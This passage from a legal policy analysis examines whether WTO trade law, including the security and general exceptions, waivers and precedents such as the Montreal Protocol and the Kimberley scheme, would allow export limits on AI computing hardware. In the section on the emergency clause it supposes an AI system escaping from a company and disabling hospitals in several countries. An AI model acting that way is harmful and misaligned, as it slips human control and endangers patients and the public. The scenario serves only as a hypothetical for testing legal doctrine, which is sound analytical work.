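A complainant would also cite Woodward and Rogoyski, who argue in their analysis of the July incident that much of the near-term cyber risk comes from how people contain and deploy models, not from how capable the models are. If so, a limit on compute would not address that cause. This could be a serious objection under Article XX, because better containment would be a less restrictive alternative. Article XXI, however, requires only a plausible connection between the measure and the security interest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supplies one by arguing that export controls are among the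 few tools that can stop a dangerous accumulation of compute in advance, because they operate at the border. The accident justification would therefore probably pass the tests on interest and connection, but fail because it fits none of the headings in Article XXI.

### Competition that could turn into conflict

AI might also endanger states by leading them to attack each other in the race to build it. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would sabotage a state close to dominance, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and holds that the leading powers already face this threat. It notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A government could present a compute limit as a way to slow the race before one state attacks another.

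This justification fits the emergency clause better than private attacks or accidents do, because the danger lies in relations between states. If governments were openly threatening each other's data centres, a panel would very likely find "latent armed conflict" or a near-breakdown in relations. The security interest would be defence in the most traditional sense, and withholding chips to slow a feared project is plainly connected with that interest.

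The exception would be harder to invoke before the threats become open. The Russian panel held that political and economic differences do not amount to an emergency on their own, and rivalry over technology consists mostly of such differences. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls mutual sabotage threats a potentially stable form of deterrence, which a complainant would quote to argue that relations had not broken down. The exporting state would have to show that the race had become worse than the competition that is normal under trade rules.

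### Could the emergency clause stretch further?

The simplest reply for a defender of AI limits is that an emergency need not be military, as the panel in the Hong Kong case allowed. Even the panel in the Russian case quoted a dictionary that defines an emergency partly as "danger or disaster throughout a region", and it counted general instability in or around a state as an emergency. If AI systems failed and cut off power and food supplies in a neighbouring country, that might well count as general instability.

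The reply removes one obstacle but leaves the larger one, that any emergency, military or not, must bring relations between countries near to breakdown. Even the broad definition the United States offered in that case referred to danger or conflict "concerning political or economic contact occurring between nations". A laboratory accident does not concern such contact until governments react to it.

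Governments might react forcefully to an accident involving AI, however. For example, an AI system might escape from a company in one country and disable hospitals in six others. If the first government denied everything and kept investigators out, the six might expel its diplomats, cut network links and stop trading with it. A panel would surely find an emergency in international relations in that case, even though the crisis began by accident. Since an emergency between some states can affect others, even a country that the system never reached could perhaps rely on the exception.

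A limit on chips would then be lawful only after the disaster it was meant to prevent. A government that had adopted its limit years earlier might argue that the restriction continues into the emergency. The post *If I were an Appellate Body. Post 1* notes that the Saudi panel accepted measures "of a continuing nature", but those had begun during a conflict. Adopting the limit again once the emergency starts would be safer.

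The clause's drafting history gives limited support to a state that wants to act early. According to the same post, the first American draft of 1946 covered action "in time of war or imminent threat of war". The US military departments found "imminent threat" too restrictive and feared that using the clause would look like an act of war. The next version read "international emergency". American officials then worried that this might include economic emergencies, so they changed it to "emergency in international relations".

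The drafters wanted governments to be able to prepare before a war began. An escaped AI system could easily be an "international emergency", but it is much less clearly an "emergency in international relations". The drafters narrowed the wording for reasons unrelated to technology, but the narrower wording also applies to AI accidents.

A government could also try to defend its compute limit by citing an existing war or other crisis. After the steel rulings, *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) asked what would have happened if the United States had cited China, the Middle East or the war in Ukraine instead of a surplus of steel. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* in the steel case treats the words about war and emergency as limits on when a member may act, not on which interests it may protect. On that reading, a government could try this defense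 even if the war had nothing to do with AI.

Citing an existing war as the emergency would work for limits on chips that might reach one of the armies involved. It should fail for limits meant to prevent AI accidents, because panels look for interests that arise from the emergency, and a war between two states does not make a laboratory in a third more likely to lose control of its models. A government that tries the argument anyway would do better to raise it early. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) reports that the United States argued for an emergency in the steel case only in its closing statements, and the complainants objected to the timing.

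The most ambitious reply is that panels should read the clause in the light of new threats. In *US – Shrimp*, the Appellate Body read "exhaustible natural resources" to include sea turtles, rejecting the complainants' argument that the phrase meant finite resources such as minerals. "Emergency" is just as general, and panels could read it just as broadly. The words that follow, "in international relations", are harder to extend. New dangers can cause an emergency in international relations, but a danger does not automatically amount to one.

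### Climate change, pandemics and cyber threats

Lawyers have had much the same argument about other non-military threats. Hrynkiv explains in *Legal and Policy Responses to National Security Measures in International Economic Law* (2023) that panels may leave out cyber threats, weak infrastructure and climate change if they read the exceptions too narrowly, but that too broad a reading would allow any measure and make trade commitments meaningless. She adds that international law has no general, unwritten security exception to fill gaps in a treaty, so a state facing a danger outside Article XXI cannot simply claim that its wider security made the measure necessary.

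The Hong Kong panel leaned towards a narrow reading of the exception. In a passage quoted in *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024), it listed "political, economic, social, and environmental tensions" as normal features of the world that governments usually manage within the rules. The panel was not ruling on climate change, but its reasoning would make a climate case difficult. *If I were an Appellate Body* objects that this approach destroys the exception's use as a safety valve, and favours asking instead whether an urgent and serious situation had given rise to essential security interests.

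If a panel asked that question, a government citing an AI danger would be far more likely to succeed, because it could win by showing what it feared and why. But this approach would give the words "in international relations" little effect, and the panel would need another way to reject claims based on problems such as a steel surplus. It would probably have to examine the evidence for the danger much as panels do under Article XX.

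Climate change, like an accident with AI, involves no enemy. Every large economy contributes to it, including the one that wants to restrict trade, and most of the harm is still to come. Both dangers call for rules that also bind the state imposing them, which is closer to how Article XX works than to the security exception. A panel that refused to treat warming as an emergency would find it hard to treat a forecast about AI as one, unless the AI danger were much more sudden.

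Pandemics are sudden, and there is some precedent for treating them as a security matter. In 2014 the UN Security Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. The Hong Kong panel used the UN Charter's list of such threats to illustrate how grave a situation must be under Article XXI, so a similar finding about AI would considerably help a government invoking the exception. But the Council acted on Ebola when people were already dying, and China and the United States could each veto a resolution on AI. The pandemic comparison is closest for a disease designed with AI, because its release would cause an actual pandemic.

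Of the possible dangers from AI, cyber threats have the most support in government practice as a security concern. Svetlicinii and Su describe how states, which used to divide goods into civilian and military, increasingly classify them as dual-use for reasons such as cybersecurity, anti-terrorism and human rights. This change could eventually influence how members understand security. For now, it shows only what governments put on their control lists, and Svetlicinii and Su still read the military-supply clause as requiring a military purpose.

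The closest argument about AI itself is in *Artificial Intelligence and International Economic Law*. One chapter argues that sanctions against AI policies that undermine national security may be consistent with WTO law, partly because of the security exception. Those sanctions respond to another government's choices, so they involve a dispute between states from the start. The argument therefore supports the cases of military use and destabilising competition, but it barely applies to a company's mistake.

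Hrynkiv proposes treating conventional and novel security measures differently. A state responding to a novel threat would face extra checks on its good faith, and its trading partners could receive compensation or retaliate. This would suit a compute limit well, because the state could act early and compensate its partners for the trade it blocked. But this is a proposed reform, so a government defending a limit today has to rely on the existing text.

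### Versions A and B

Version A of the running example makes only one rival's buyers accept safety conditions, while version B makes everybody accept them. On the panels' reading of Article XXI, the results would probably be these:

| Danger the state cites | Version A: one rival | Version B: every buyer |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's army | Yes for the army's suppliers, doubtful for other buyers | Yes for the army's suppliers, no for everyone else |
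| Biological attack by private groups | Arguable under XXI(c), but an odd fit for a single country | Arguable under XXI(c) for screening and checks, weak for the cap |
| Cyberattack by private groups | No, unless relations have nearly broken down | No, unless relations have nearly broken down |
| Loss of control | No, until an incident sets states against each other | No, until an incident sets states against each other |
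| Destabilising competition | Yes once the threats are open | Probably yes once the threats are open |

Version A has the advantage when the exporting state can point to a hostile government. Article XXI does not prohibit singling out a country, and naming an adversary makes it easier to explain both the emergency and the measure's link to it. Version A's inspections weaken this defense somewhat because they require the kind of cooperation that the Hong Kong panel treated as evidence against an emergency, so an outright ban might be easier to defend than a sale subject to inspection.

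Version B restricts exports even to allies with whom the exporting state has no dispute. The security exception could still apply, because the emergency may be between other countries and chips sold to an ally can end up with an enemy. But the state would have to explain why a risk of diversion justifies a cap on its own companies and on every buyer in friendly countries. It could more easily argue that large training runs are dangerous wherever they happen, which is an argument under Article XX.

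A measure that covers everyone is therefore easier to justify under Article XX, while one aimed at an adversary is easier to justify under Article XXI, the security exception. A state that is worried about accidents but takes legal advice only on the security exception could end up designing a measure aimed at a rival, which would do little about accidents.

USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2022) argues in the Hong Kong case that the security exception is fully self-judging. On that reading, every entry in the table becomes yes, because a panel could only record that the exporting state had invoked the exception.

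Winning on this basis would fully protect a safety limit legally, but it would do very little to persuade other states that the limit is a legitimate safety measure and not just a weapon in a trade war. The panel would not have addressed whether AI is dangerous or whether the limit makes sense, and the same reasoning would have protected a steel tariff. The rival could respond by embargoing the minerals that chipmakers need, with the same legal protection.

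### When safety is not the only motive

Article XXI does not mention disguised restrictions on trade, so a panel would consider evidence of a commercial motive when assessing good faith. The panel in the Russia case gave the example of a state that acts in bad faith by relabelling a trade interest as a security interest. Having a commercial motive alongside a security one does not necessarily show bad faith. The panel connected the emergency with Ukraine's choice of the European Union over Russia's own trade bloc, but it did not treat Russia's economic disappointment as a reason to reject the defence.

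Russia's emergency, however, was close to war. The risk of an AI accident is a long way from war, so signs that a government had another purpose would weaken its claim to the exception more than they would have weakened Russia's.

The most awkward of these is a stated wish to stay ahead in technology. Svetlicinii and Su quote Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, who called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a "national security imperative". There is a serious argument for this view. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects a nation's power to depend partly on how many AI chips it has, and a state that falls far behind may be unable to defend itself. But if technological leadership is itself an essential security interest, a government could relabel almost any trade interest in advanced industry as a security interest. The wish to stay ahead also contradicts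 the safety case, because a country can't keep its lead in frontier AI without continuing to train the systems it calls dangerous.

Exemptions for domestic firms are a subtler problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule exempts American companies, which fits a concern about diversion. If a government defended the same exemption as protection against loss of control, a panel might compare it with Saudi Arabia's tolerance of the pirate broadcaster, a policy that did nothing to serve its stated purpose.

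Deals with other governments raise similar doubts. The United States exempted some steel or aluminium products from Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea from its 2018 duties. In China's case, the WTO panel found that these exemptions broke the most-favoured-nation rule. It had already found no emergency, so it did not discuss what the exemptions revealed about the motive for the duties. Hrynkiv observes that states now impose security measures for purposes as different as responding to a war and getting a partner to negotiate about trade. If a government lifted a compute limit in return for lower tariffs on its cars, a complainant would question whether the danger had been real.

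A licence fee would need the same kind of explanation. A fee that pays for inspectors supports the safety aim, but taking a share of the seller's revenue does not, because it makes the chips no less dangerous and gives the treasury a reason to approve more sales.

Even people who want limits for safety tend to have other reasons too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes export controls as part of a mechanism for pausing AI, would set the permitted quantities of chips according to "safety, geopolitical, and developmental considerations". That may be sensible policy, since no large government will ignore geopolitics, but in a dispute the other side would cite the word "geopolitical" as evidence that the limits were not purely for safety.

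The Saudi panel judged the two measures before it separately and accepted one of them, which suggests that a government with several motives could write separate rules. One rule would refuse chips to companies that supply a rival's army, and the government would defend it under the military-supply clause. The other would impose safety conditions on every buyer, at home and abroad, and the government would defend it under Article XX(b). A minister's speech about staying ahead of the rival would weaken the defence of the first rule much less than that of the second.

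## 1987 to 2026: trade limits backed by an international agreement

In version C of the running example, a group of states agrees to limit compute and restricts chip sales to countries that have not joined. Governments have made similar agreements before, on substances that destroy the ozone layer, ingredients for chemical and nuclear weapons, and diamonds that pay for wars. No GATT or WTO panel has ruled on whether the limits those agreements place on trade with non-members are lawful. A lawyer defending version C would have to rely on what the negotiators said, how governments behaved afterwards and, for diamonds, a formal exemption from WTO rules.

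### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits substances such as CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators worried that factories would move to countries outside the agreement. The original text, printed in East Germany's official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), required each party to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within one year of the protocol's entry into force.

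The protocol restricted exports to non-parties through an accounting rule. It capped each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From January 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. Suppose a country with a cap of 100 tonnes makes 120, imports none and exports 30. If the 30 tonnes go to other parties, its consumption is 90 tonnes and it complies. If they go to non-parties, its consumption is 120 tonnes and it has broken the protocol. In 1990 the parties also agreed to ban exports to non-parties outright.

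A compute agreement could copy the accounting rule. Each chip-producing state would have a national allowance of compute, and chips sold to countries outside the agreement would count against it as if they had remained in the producing state. This would probably still breach GATT Article XI, but it would restrict trade less than a ban does, and the exporting state would bear part of the burden.

The protocol's negotiators considered the GATT. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), from a meeting in Vienna that February, records a trade sub-group's provisional view that Article XX(b), on life and health, would permit treating parties and non-parties differently, and that paragraph (g), on natural resources, possibly would too. In either case, the measures would have to be clearly shown not to be arbitrary or unjustifiable. Several experts thought there would be no discrimination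 at all.

One argument for the experts' view is that Article XX prohibits unjustified discrimination only between countries "where the same conditions prevail". A country that controls CFCs and one that doesn't are arguably in different conditions. The protocol supports this argument because it distinguishes between countries by their controls. It lets the parties trade with a non-party that submits data showing that it obeys the same limits.

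No government challenged these trade limits under the GATT or at the WTO. Every UN member has since joined the protocol, so almost no government remains outside it to bring a challenge.

### Chemical and nuclear supplies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, with different rules for selling to outsiders:

- **Schedule 1** contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no civilian use. Parties may transfer them only to other parties.
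- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals with some industrial uses. Since April 2000 parties have generally been unable to trade them with non-parties.
- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Parties may sell these to a non-party if its government certifies that the use is peaceful.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* counts 193 countries that have ratified the convention. Egypt and Israel, both WTO members, have not ratified it, and neither has brought a WTO complaint about its transfer rules. The parties never asked for a waiver. If challenged, they would presumably rely on Article XX(b) or the security exception, and also on Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. The convention's graded schedules would suit compute well. An agreement could bar sales of the largest clusters to outsiders and allow sales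 of smaller ones if the buyer provides a certificate, which would make the restriction easier to defend as necessary.

Nuclear suppliers have a simpler defence because the security exception covers fissionable materials separately, without requiring a military buyer or an emergency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids parties to supply these materials, or equipment specially designed to process them, to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can account for the material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, maintains shared lists of controlled exports but has no treaty of its own.

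In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual conditions, although India had tested nuclear weapons and remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article XXI has no discrimination test, so the exemption did not endanger the group's legal position. A compute agreement that relied on Article XX could not exempt a large country just to improve relations with it, because the ruling on Brazil's tyre ban requires an exemption to be related to the danger that the trade limits address.

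Jaffe found two complaints brought against security export controls before 2022, and neither challenged the nuclear or chemical regimes. China contrasts the American control list with a shorter international list, which draws on Resolution 1540 and the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A country that wants its chip controls to look normal therefore has good reason to get chips onto an agreed list first.

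### Diamonds and the waiver

Around 2000, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone were paying for their wars with rough diamonds. The UN Security Council banned imports of diamonds from Liberia, and of diamonds from Angola and Sierra Leone that lacked a certificate from the country's legitimate government. These sanctions failed to keep the banned diamonds out of the legitimate trade, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation implementing the Kimberley Process certification scheme* (2002). The Kimberley scheme began in January 2003. Its participants certify the rough diamonds they export and refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants.

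On 15 May 2003 the WTO's General Council granted a waiver, backdated to the start of the year. The White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003) lists the suspended provisions as the main paragraphs of GATT Articles I, XI and XIII. A chip licence aimed at one country would breach the same three articles. The waiver covers measures "necessary to prohibit" trade with non-participants, and any WTO member can use it by notifying the organisation. It doesn't cover the certificates that participants require from one another.

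Because the US Congress took the legal question seriously, its diamond law could take effect only once the president certified that either a WTO waiver or a binding Security Council decision was in force. The law applies only while one of them remains in force. According to the statutory notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, a trade information site, WTO members repeatedly extended the waiver, most recently in 2018, when they extended it to the end of 2024. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) shows that a request for another extension was on the General Council's agenda in December 2024.

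Participants still cited the waiver afterwards. The WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5105 (v.7)* (2025) records a January 2025 notification in which Hong Kong reported a ban on exporting rough diamonds to non-participants and justified it by the waiver. The same ban applied to AI clusters would be very close to version C. In its own notification, recorded in the WTO's *European Union #229 (v.4)* (2024), the EU also relied on the waiver and reported non-automatic licences as well as prohibitions.

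The Kimberley Process has been hard to update. It covers diamonds that finance rebel movements, and many participants want it to cover violence by governments too. Its 60 participants, representing 86 countries, ended their 2024 meeting without an agreed communiqué, according to the UN General Assembly's draft resolution *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2025). At the next meeting, they failed to agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds, according to *Kimberley Process* (2025), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The American executive order of 2003 also ties US law to the scheme as it stood on 25 April that year, excluding later changes.

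Such rigidity would do more damage to a compute agreement, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model, while diamonds change little from year to year. A waiver for a fixed threshold could be out of date before its first renewal. The waiver would therefore have to cover later thresholds too, and other WTO members might hesitate to approve limits that nobody had yet set.

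### Four legal routes, from most to least secure

States that wanted to restrict chip sales to outsiders could rely on any of these:

| Route | Who has to agree | Effect on a WTO member outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council decision | Nine of the Council's fifteen members, with no veto | Must accept the restriction, and may have to apply it too |
| WTO waiver | Three quarters of WTO members, in practice all of them | Cannot enforce the waived articles |
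| Consent among the parties | Each party | None |
| The general or security exceptions | Nobody | Can complain, and a panel decides |

Article XXI(c) lets a member act "in pursuance of its obligations" under the UN Charter for maintaining international peace and security. It lacks the words "which it considers", so a panel could check whether the obligation exists and whether the measure carries it out. If both are true, the defence is very strong, because obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties.

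A defence under Article XXI(c) requires the Security Council to have imposed an obligation, and it often does less. In July 2000 the Council required states to prohibit imports of rough diamonds from Sierra Leone, apart from those its government certified, and that decision would support the defence. In January 2003 it unanimously expressed strong support for the Kimberley scheme in Resolution 1459, but did not require anyone to join it or to stop trading with outsiders. That resolution by itself probably would not support the defence, and the WTO waiver followed four months later. A resolution that merely welcomed an agreement on AI would leave the agreement's members in the same position.

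Resolution 1540 is binding, but it requires only "appropriate effective" export controls and defines the materials it covers partly by national control lists. If a government added AI clusters to its own list and argued that the resolution obliged it to control them, a panel might well find this circular. The argument would be more convincing if many states had listed the same clusters for the same reason, which an agreement could bring about.

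A new UN Security Council resolution could settle the matter by requiring all states to refuse to supply large computing clusters to any country that does not allow inspections. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it. It could therefore pass only if the United States and China already agreed, and it would then mainly protect them against complaints from other countries.

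The agreement that established the WTO allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances". A waiver needs the votes of three quarters of the members, or 125 of 166, but members normally look for a consensus, so one determined objector can delay a request. The decision must include an end date, and members review the waiver every year if it lasts more than a year. A country that loses trade because of the waiver may still complain under Article XXIII that it has lost a benefit, even if the country using the waiver has kept to its terms.

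Members rarely use waivers to exclude countries from trade. Seven waivers were up for annual review at the General Council's December 2024 meeting, and their titles, listed by Global Affairs Canada, show that six let members give better treatment to particular countries, mostly poor ones. The diamond waiver is unusual because it permits worse treatment. It probably passed because the scheme was open to newcomers and few governments wanted to defend rebel armies' diamond trade. A country refused AI chips would have much more to lose and could vote against a waiver.

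Some trade lawyers thought the diamond waiver was a mistake. They argued that the GATT's exceptions may already have covered the bans, and that asking for permission implied that other international agreements need the WTO's approval. The only reason given in the waiver is legal certainty. A waiver would be worth having for compute limits, because the exceptions are a much less certain defence there. The greater danger would be asking for a waiver and failing to get it, since a complainant could then point out that the exporting states had doubted their own case.

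A government that has joined a compute agreement and accepted its inspections and cap on training runs is unlikely to challenge them at the WTO, and nobody else is likely to do so on its behalf. If it changes its mind, its earlier consent may not give the other members a complete defence. In a 2015 dispute between Guatemala and Peru, the Appellate Body rejected Peru's attempt to rely on a free trade agreement between the two countries. It said that the WTO's own rules on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements take precedence over the general rule that some parties to a treaty may change it among themselves. A compute agreement should therefore include an explicit promise not to bring WTO complaints about measures it requires, although no ruling guarantees that a panel would enforce that promise.

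### Restricting a country that never agreed

Under the general law of treaties, an agreement does not bind a state that has not consented to it. A WTO member that had not joined a compute agreement would keep all its GATT rights, and a panel would apply the GATT to its complaint. The exporting states could not win by proving that the compute agreement required them to refuse the sale.

Governments defending limits on AI computing power might invoke Article XX(d) of the GATT, which permits measures needed to secure compliance with "laws or regulations". Mexico made a similar argument in a dispute over its soft drink taxes, saying they were meant to make the United States comply with a North American trade agreement. In 2006 the Appellate Body held that the phrase refers to rules in a member's domestic legal system and does not cover another country's international obligations. Brazil also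 could not justify its tyre ban by citing its duty to obey a Mercosur ruling.

An agreement would nonetheless strengthen a defence under Article XX(b). It would be evidence that many governments, including some with no chip industry to protect, regard the danger as real. In *US – Shrimp*, the Appellate Body cited environmental treaties for a similar purpose, although not all the parties to the dispute had ratified them. The agreement would also make the limit more effective, because an outsider would have almost nowhere else to buy chips if all the chip-producing states joined.

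The agreement would help most with the ban on unjustifiable discrimination. The United States lost the shrimp case partly because it had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the Asian countries that complained. It then revised its rules and began serious talks in the Indian Ocean region. Malaysia challenged it again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised measure even though those talks had not yet produced a binding treaty. The Appellate Body found it sufficient that the United States had tried in good faith to negotiate one and now accepted foreign programmes about as effective as its own.

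Before restricting sales, the founding states in version C should therefore invite every WTO member to join on the same terms. They don't have to wait until everyone accepts. They should also consider supplying outsiders that meet the same safety conditions without signing, as the Montreal Protocol allows. If they refuse to supply a hospital network in a non-member country that would accept the cap and the inspectors, they will need a better reason than that its government hasn't signed.

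The founding states have a plausible reason to insist on membership: chips last for years, and a buyer's promise to admit inspectors means little if its government can expel them. The founding states could fairly ask that government for a commitment, but requiring full membership would be harder to justify if a short agreement on inspections would be as effective.

Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips and belongs to the WTO, but it is not a UN member and cannot join most UN treaties. A compute agreement open only to UN members would therefore treat the main producer as a non-party. The Kimberley scheme avoided this problem by accepting that Taiwan's diamond trade meets its requirements, although Taiwan is not a full participant.

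An agreement helps less with a defence under the security exception. The exception's emergency clause requires a near-breakdown in relations between states, and if a hundred states declare uncontrolled AI to be dangerous, their relations with one another are, if anything, better than before. The clause might apply if a state outside the agreement began a training run that the members had prohibited, refused all inspection and was threatened by the members.

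### What the proposals would ask of trade

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the "pause button" paper of 2025, proposes the most extensive controls. Governments would limit production of high-performance chips, keep a worldwide register of them, and set a quota for each buyer. The paper compares the production limits to those of the oil exporters' group OPEC. A council convened under the G7, the OECD or the UN would set the thresholds and maintain the lists. The paper discusses enforcement at length but does not explain how the quotas would comply with WTO rules.

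The choice of host could matter in a dispute. If seven rich countries wrote the rules and assigned everyone else a quota, they would have trouble showing that they had negotiated with the countries affected. A UN body would have less trouble showing this, but it would probably take longer to reach agreement.

The paper's penalties create another legal problem. They include cutting off violators' chip supplies, which reduces the danger directly, and "market access bans". If those bans covered a violator's other goods, such as cars, they would put pressure on the violator without making any data centre safer. Article XX(b) would be a poor defence for such bans against a country outside the agreement, so the members would need a Security Council decision or a waiver.

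*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes requiring a licence for each sale of high-end AI chips, which would list the chips, the recipient and any planned resale. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported whenever they resold or moved chips, while violators could lose future shipments. The proposal follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, an informal body that coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods. The authors reject a voluntary moratorium because countries could not verify it, and expect each power to guard its chips out of self-interest.

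This is easier to reconcile with trade law than the pause button, because the targets are terrorists and "small pariah states". Resolution 1540 already deals with terrorists, at least for biological or chemical weapons. Several of the states usually meant, such as North Korea and Iran, are outside the WTO and so have no GATT rights to enforce. But the licences would still apply to ordinary buyers in WTO member countries, and would breach Article XI unless an exception covered them.

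Other drafts rely more on a formal treaty. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain, in which countries accept limits in return for access to the technology. That bargain gives outsiders a reason to join, but makes access depend on membership, the feature a WTO panel would examine most closely. Scher and colleagues feared that a member might leave. If one did, it would regain its freedom to complain at the WTO that same day, unless it had clearly given up that freedom.

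Ansari also mentions a "conditional AI safety treaty" proposed by Scholefield and colleagues. It would require strict oversight of training above a compute threshold and let safety institutes pause training if the risks became unacceptable. Developers who passed the checks could continue, so the treaty would restrict trade less than a flat cap. If the checks can detect the danger, it would also answer a complainant who argues that supervised training is a reasonable alternative to prohibition.

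All of these agreements depend on verification, and Ansari finds that the tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms he reviews, several already work in data centres whose operators cooperate. For example, software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to hide the training. Power meters and heat sensors can find a large cluster from outside, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

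These gaps currently help the exporting states, because if nobody can tell from a distance what a cluster is doing, they have a good reason to demand inspections and to refuse sales to countries that won't allow them. Better hardware would weaken that reason. The pause button paper describes chips that stop working once they have used up a licensed amount of computing and need a new licence to continue. An exporter could sell such chips to a non-member and decline to renew the licence if something went wrong. Once that worked reliably, a complete ban on sales to non-members would be hard to defend as necessary. The paper estimates that a basic version could be ready within a year through software updates, but rates its resistance to tampering as low. Ansari argues that a treaty can rely, as nuclear inspectors do, on equipment that reveals tampering even if it cannot prevent it.

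### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed AI, but their best-known talks have not dealt with limits on compute. Their officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a narrow commitment about losing control of AI, and it required neither country to change what it bought or sold.

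Since then, the United States has extended its controls to rented compute, and China has called the controls economic coercion. China would need a compute agreement to offer some relief from them. The United States would want inspections in return, and both governments would have to let foreigners inspect data centres they regard as strategic assets.

If other chip-producing states went ahead with the United States but without China, version C would be much like version A with more exporters. China would be the outsider with the most to lose, and it already has a complaint pending about the American chip controls. A panel would want to know whether the members had seriously invited China to join, and whether a Chinese buyer that accepted the cap and the inspectors could get the chips. If either answer was no, the agreement would add little to the members' defence under Article XX, and they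 would have to rely on the security exception instead.

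## 2019 to 2026: can the WTO enforce, or host, rules on AI hardware?

A WTO member that loses a dispute over chips can usually stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The United States did this at a meeting on 24 February 2026, with the ruling against its clean-energy tax credits. At the same meeting it blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to start filling the Appellate Body's seats (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

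One government can block appointments because they need a consensus. The United States did so for the hundredth time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. By 24 November it had done so 102 times, and 132 WTO members were backing the proposal to start appointments. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that the treaties do not contain, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

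WTO members can still start a case. A defendant can refuse the first request for a panel, as the United States did when Brazil asked for one in November, but it cannot refuse the second. China could therefore get a panel on the American chip controls within a few months of asking, and the panel would probably publish a report.

A panel report has some value even if WTO members never adopt it. China and Türkiye have had one since July 2026 in their dispute over electric vehicles, and they keep asking the other members to delay its adoption while they negotiate. A ruling on chips could likewise strengthen one side's position in talks.

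The missing appeal stage can also hurt a government that wins. Suppose a panel accepted version B of the running example, under which every buyer at home and abroad must meet the same safety conditions. The complainant could appeal, leaving the exporting state with a favourable report that WTO members never adopted. A state therefore cannot be sure of getting the WTO's approval for a safety limit unless its opponent agrees not to appeal.

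### The members who can still appeal

Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The WTO's dispute rules let two governments agree to arbitration, and these members have promised in advance to use it for their appeals. Arbitrators chosen at random from a pool of ten hear each appeal, and their decision is binding.

In October 2025, the arrangement covered 58 members and 59.5 percent of world trade, according to MLex's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO’s alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the totals were 62 members and 60.4 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The new members have added little trade, and the United States has not joined.

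The arrangement applies only if both sides belong to it. The European Union repeatedly asked Indonesia to use it in a dispute over stainless steel. Both governments had appealed to the empty Appellate Body in November 2025, so even the EU, the arrangement's main sponsor, will appeal that way against a non-member.

China, Japan and the European Union, which includes the Netherlands, all take part in this arrangement. China could therefore obtain a binding ruling on Dutch or Japanese controls over chipmaking machines, but not on the American controls that those governments followed. Its pending complaint names only the United States. Japan and the European Union could also obtain a binding ruling on Chinese limits on mineral exports.

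The same would be true of version C, where a group of states restricts chip sales to countries outside an agreement on AI. If a country that was denied chips belonged to the arrangement, it could enforce a ruling against Japan or the Netherlands but not against the United States, even though all three had applied the same rule. The agreement's founding states would need to decide beforehand how to share the risk of such rulings.

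### Paying for a security measure instead of defending it

The United States has tied the repair of the system to the security exception. In *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, a Peterson Institute paper, Maruyama and Wolff (2023) say the American "red line" is that no panel may review a security claim. Both have been general counsel to the US trade representative, and Wolff was also a deputy head of the WTO, so they know the American position well and have some sympathy with it. In *On WTO Reform*, a paper of December 2025, the United States asked members to add three subjects to the reform talks: the security exception, the most-favoured-nation rule and the role of the WTO's staff.

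Maruyama and Wolff consider the disagreement with other members over review impossible to resolve, and propose a way around it:

1. A member invokes the security exception, and no panel examines whether it applies.
2. Members whose trade suffers negotiate with it over compensation for a short period, perhaps 60 days.
3. If the talks fail, they may withdraw trade concessions of equal value at once, without the WTO's permission.
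4. If the first member thinks the response is excessive, a panel decides only whether the amount is right.

They think willing members could start doing this without amending any treaty. In another version, a panel would first estimate the damage within 60 days, under the existing rule on lost benefits.

Their case is mainly practical. A government that believes its security is at stake will ignore a ruling against it, and by January 2023 losing parties had made 15 appeals that nobody could hear. Ordinary litigation takes three to five years, during which a government with a sham security claim keeps its restriction without penalty. Quick retaliation would penalise such claims. They add that large trading countries already retaliate without permission, so the proposal would partly legalise this practice.

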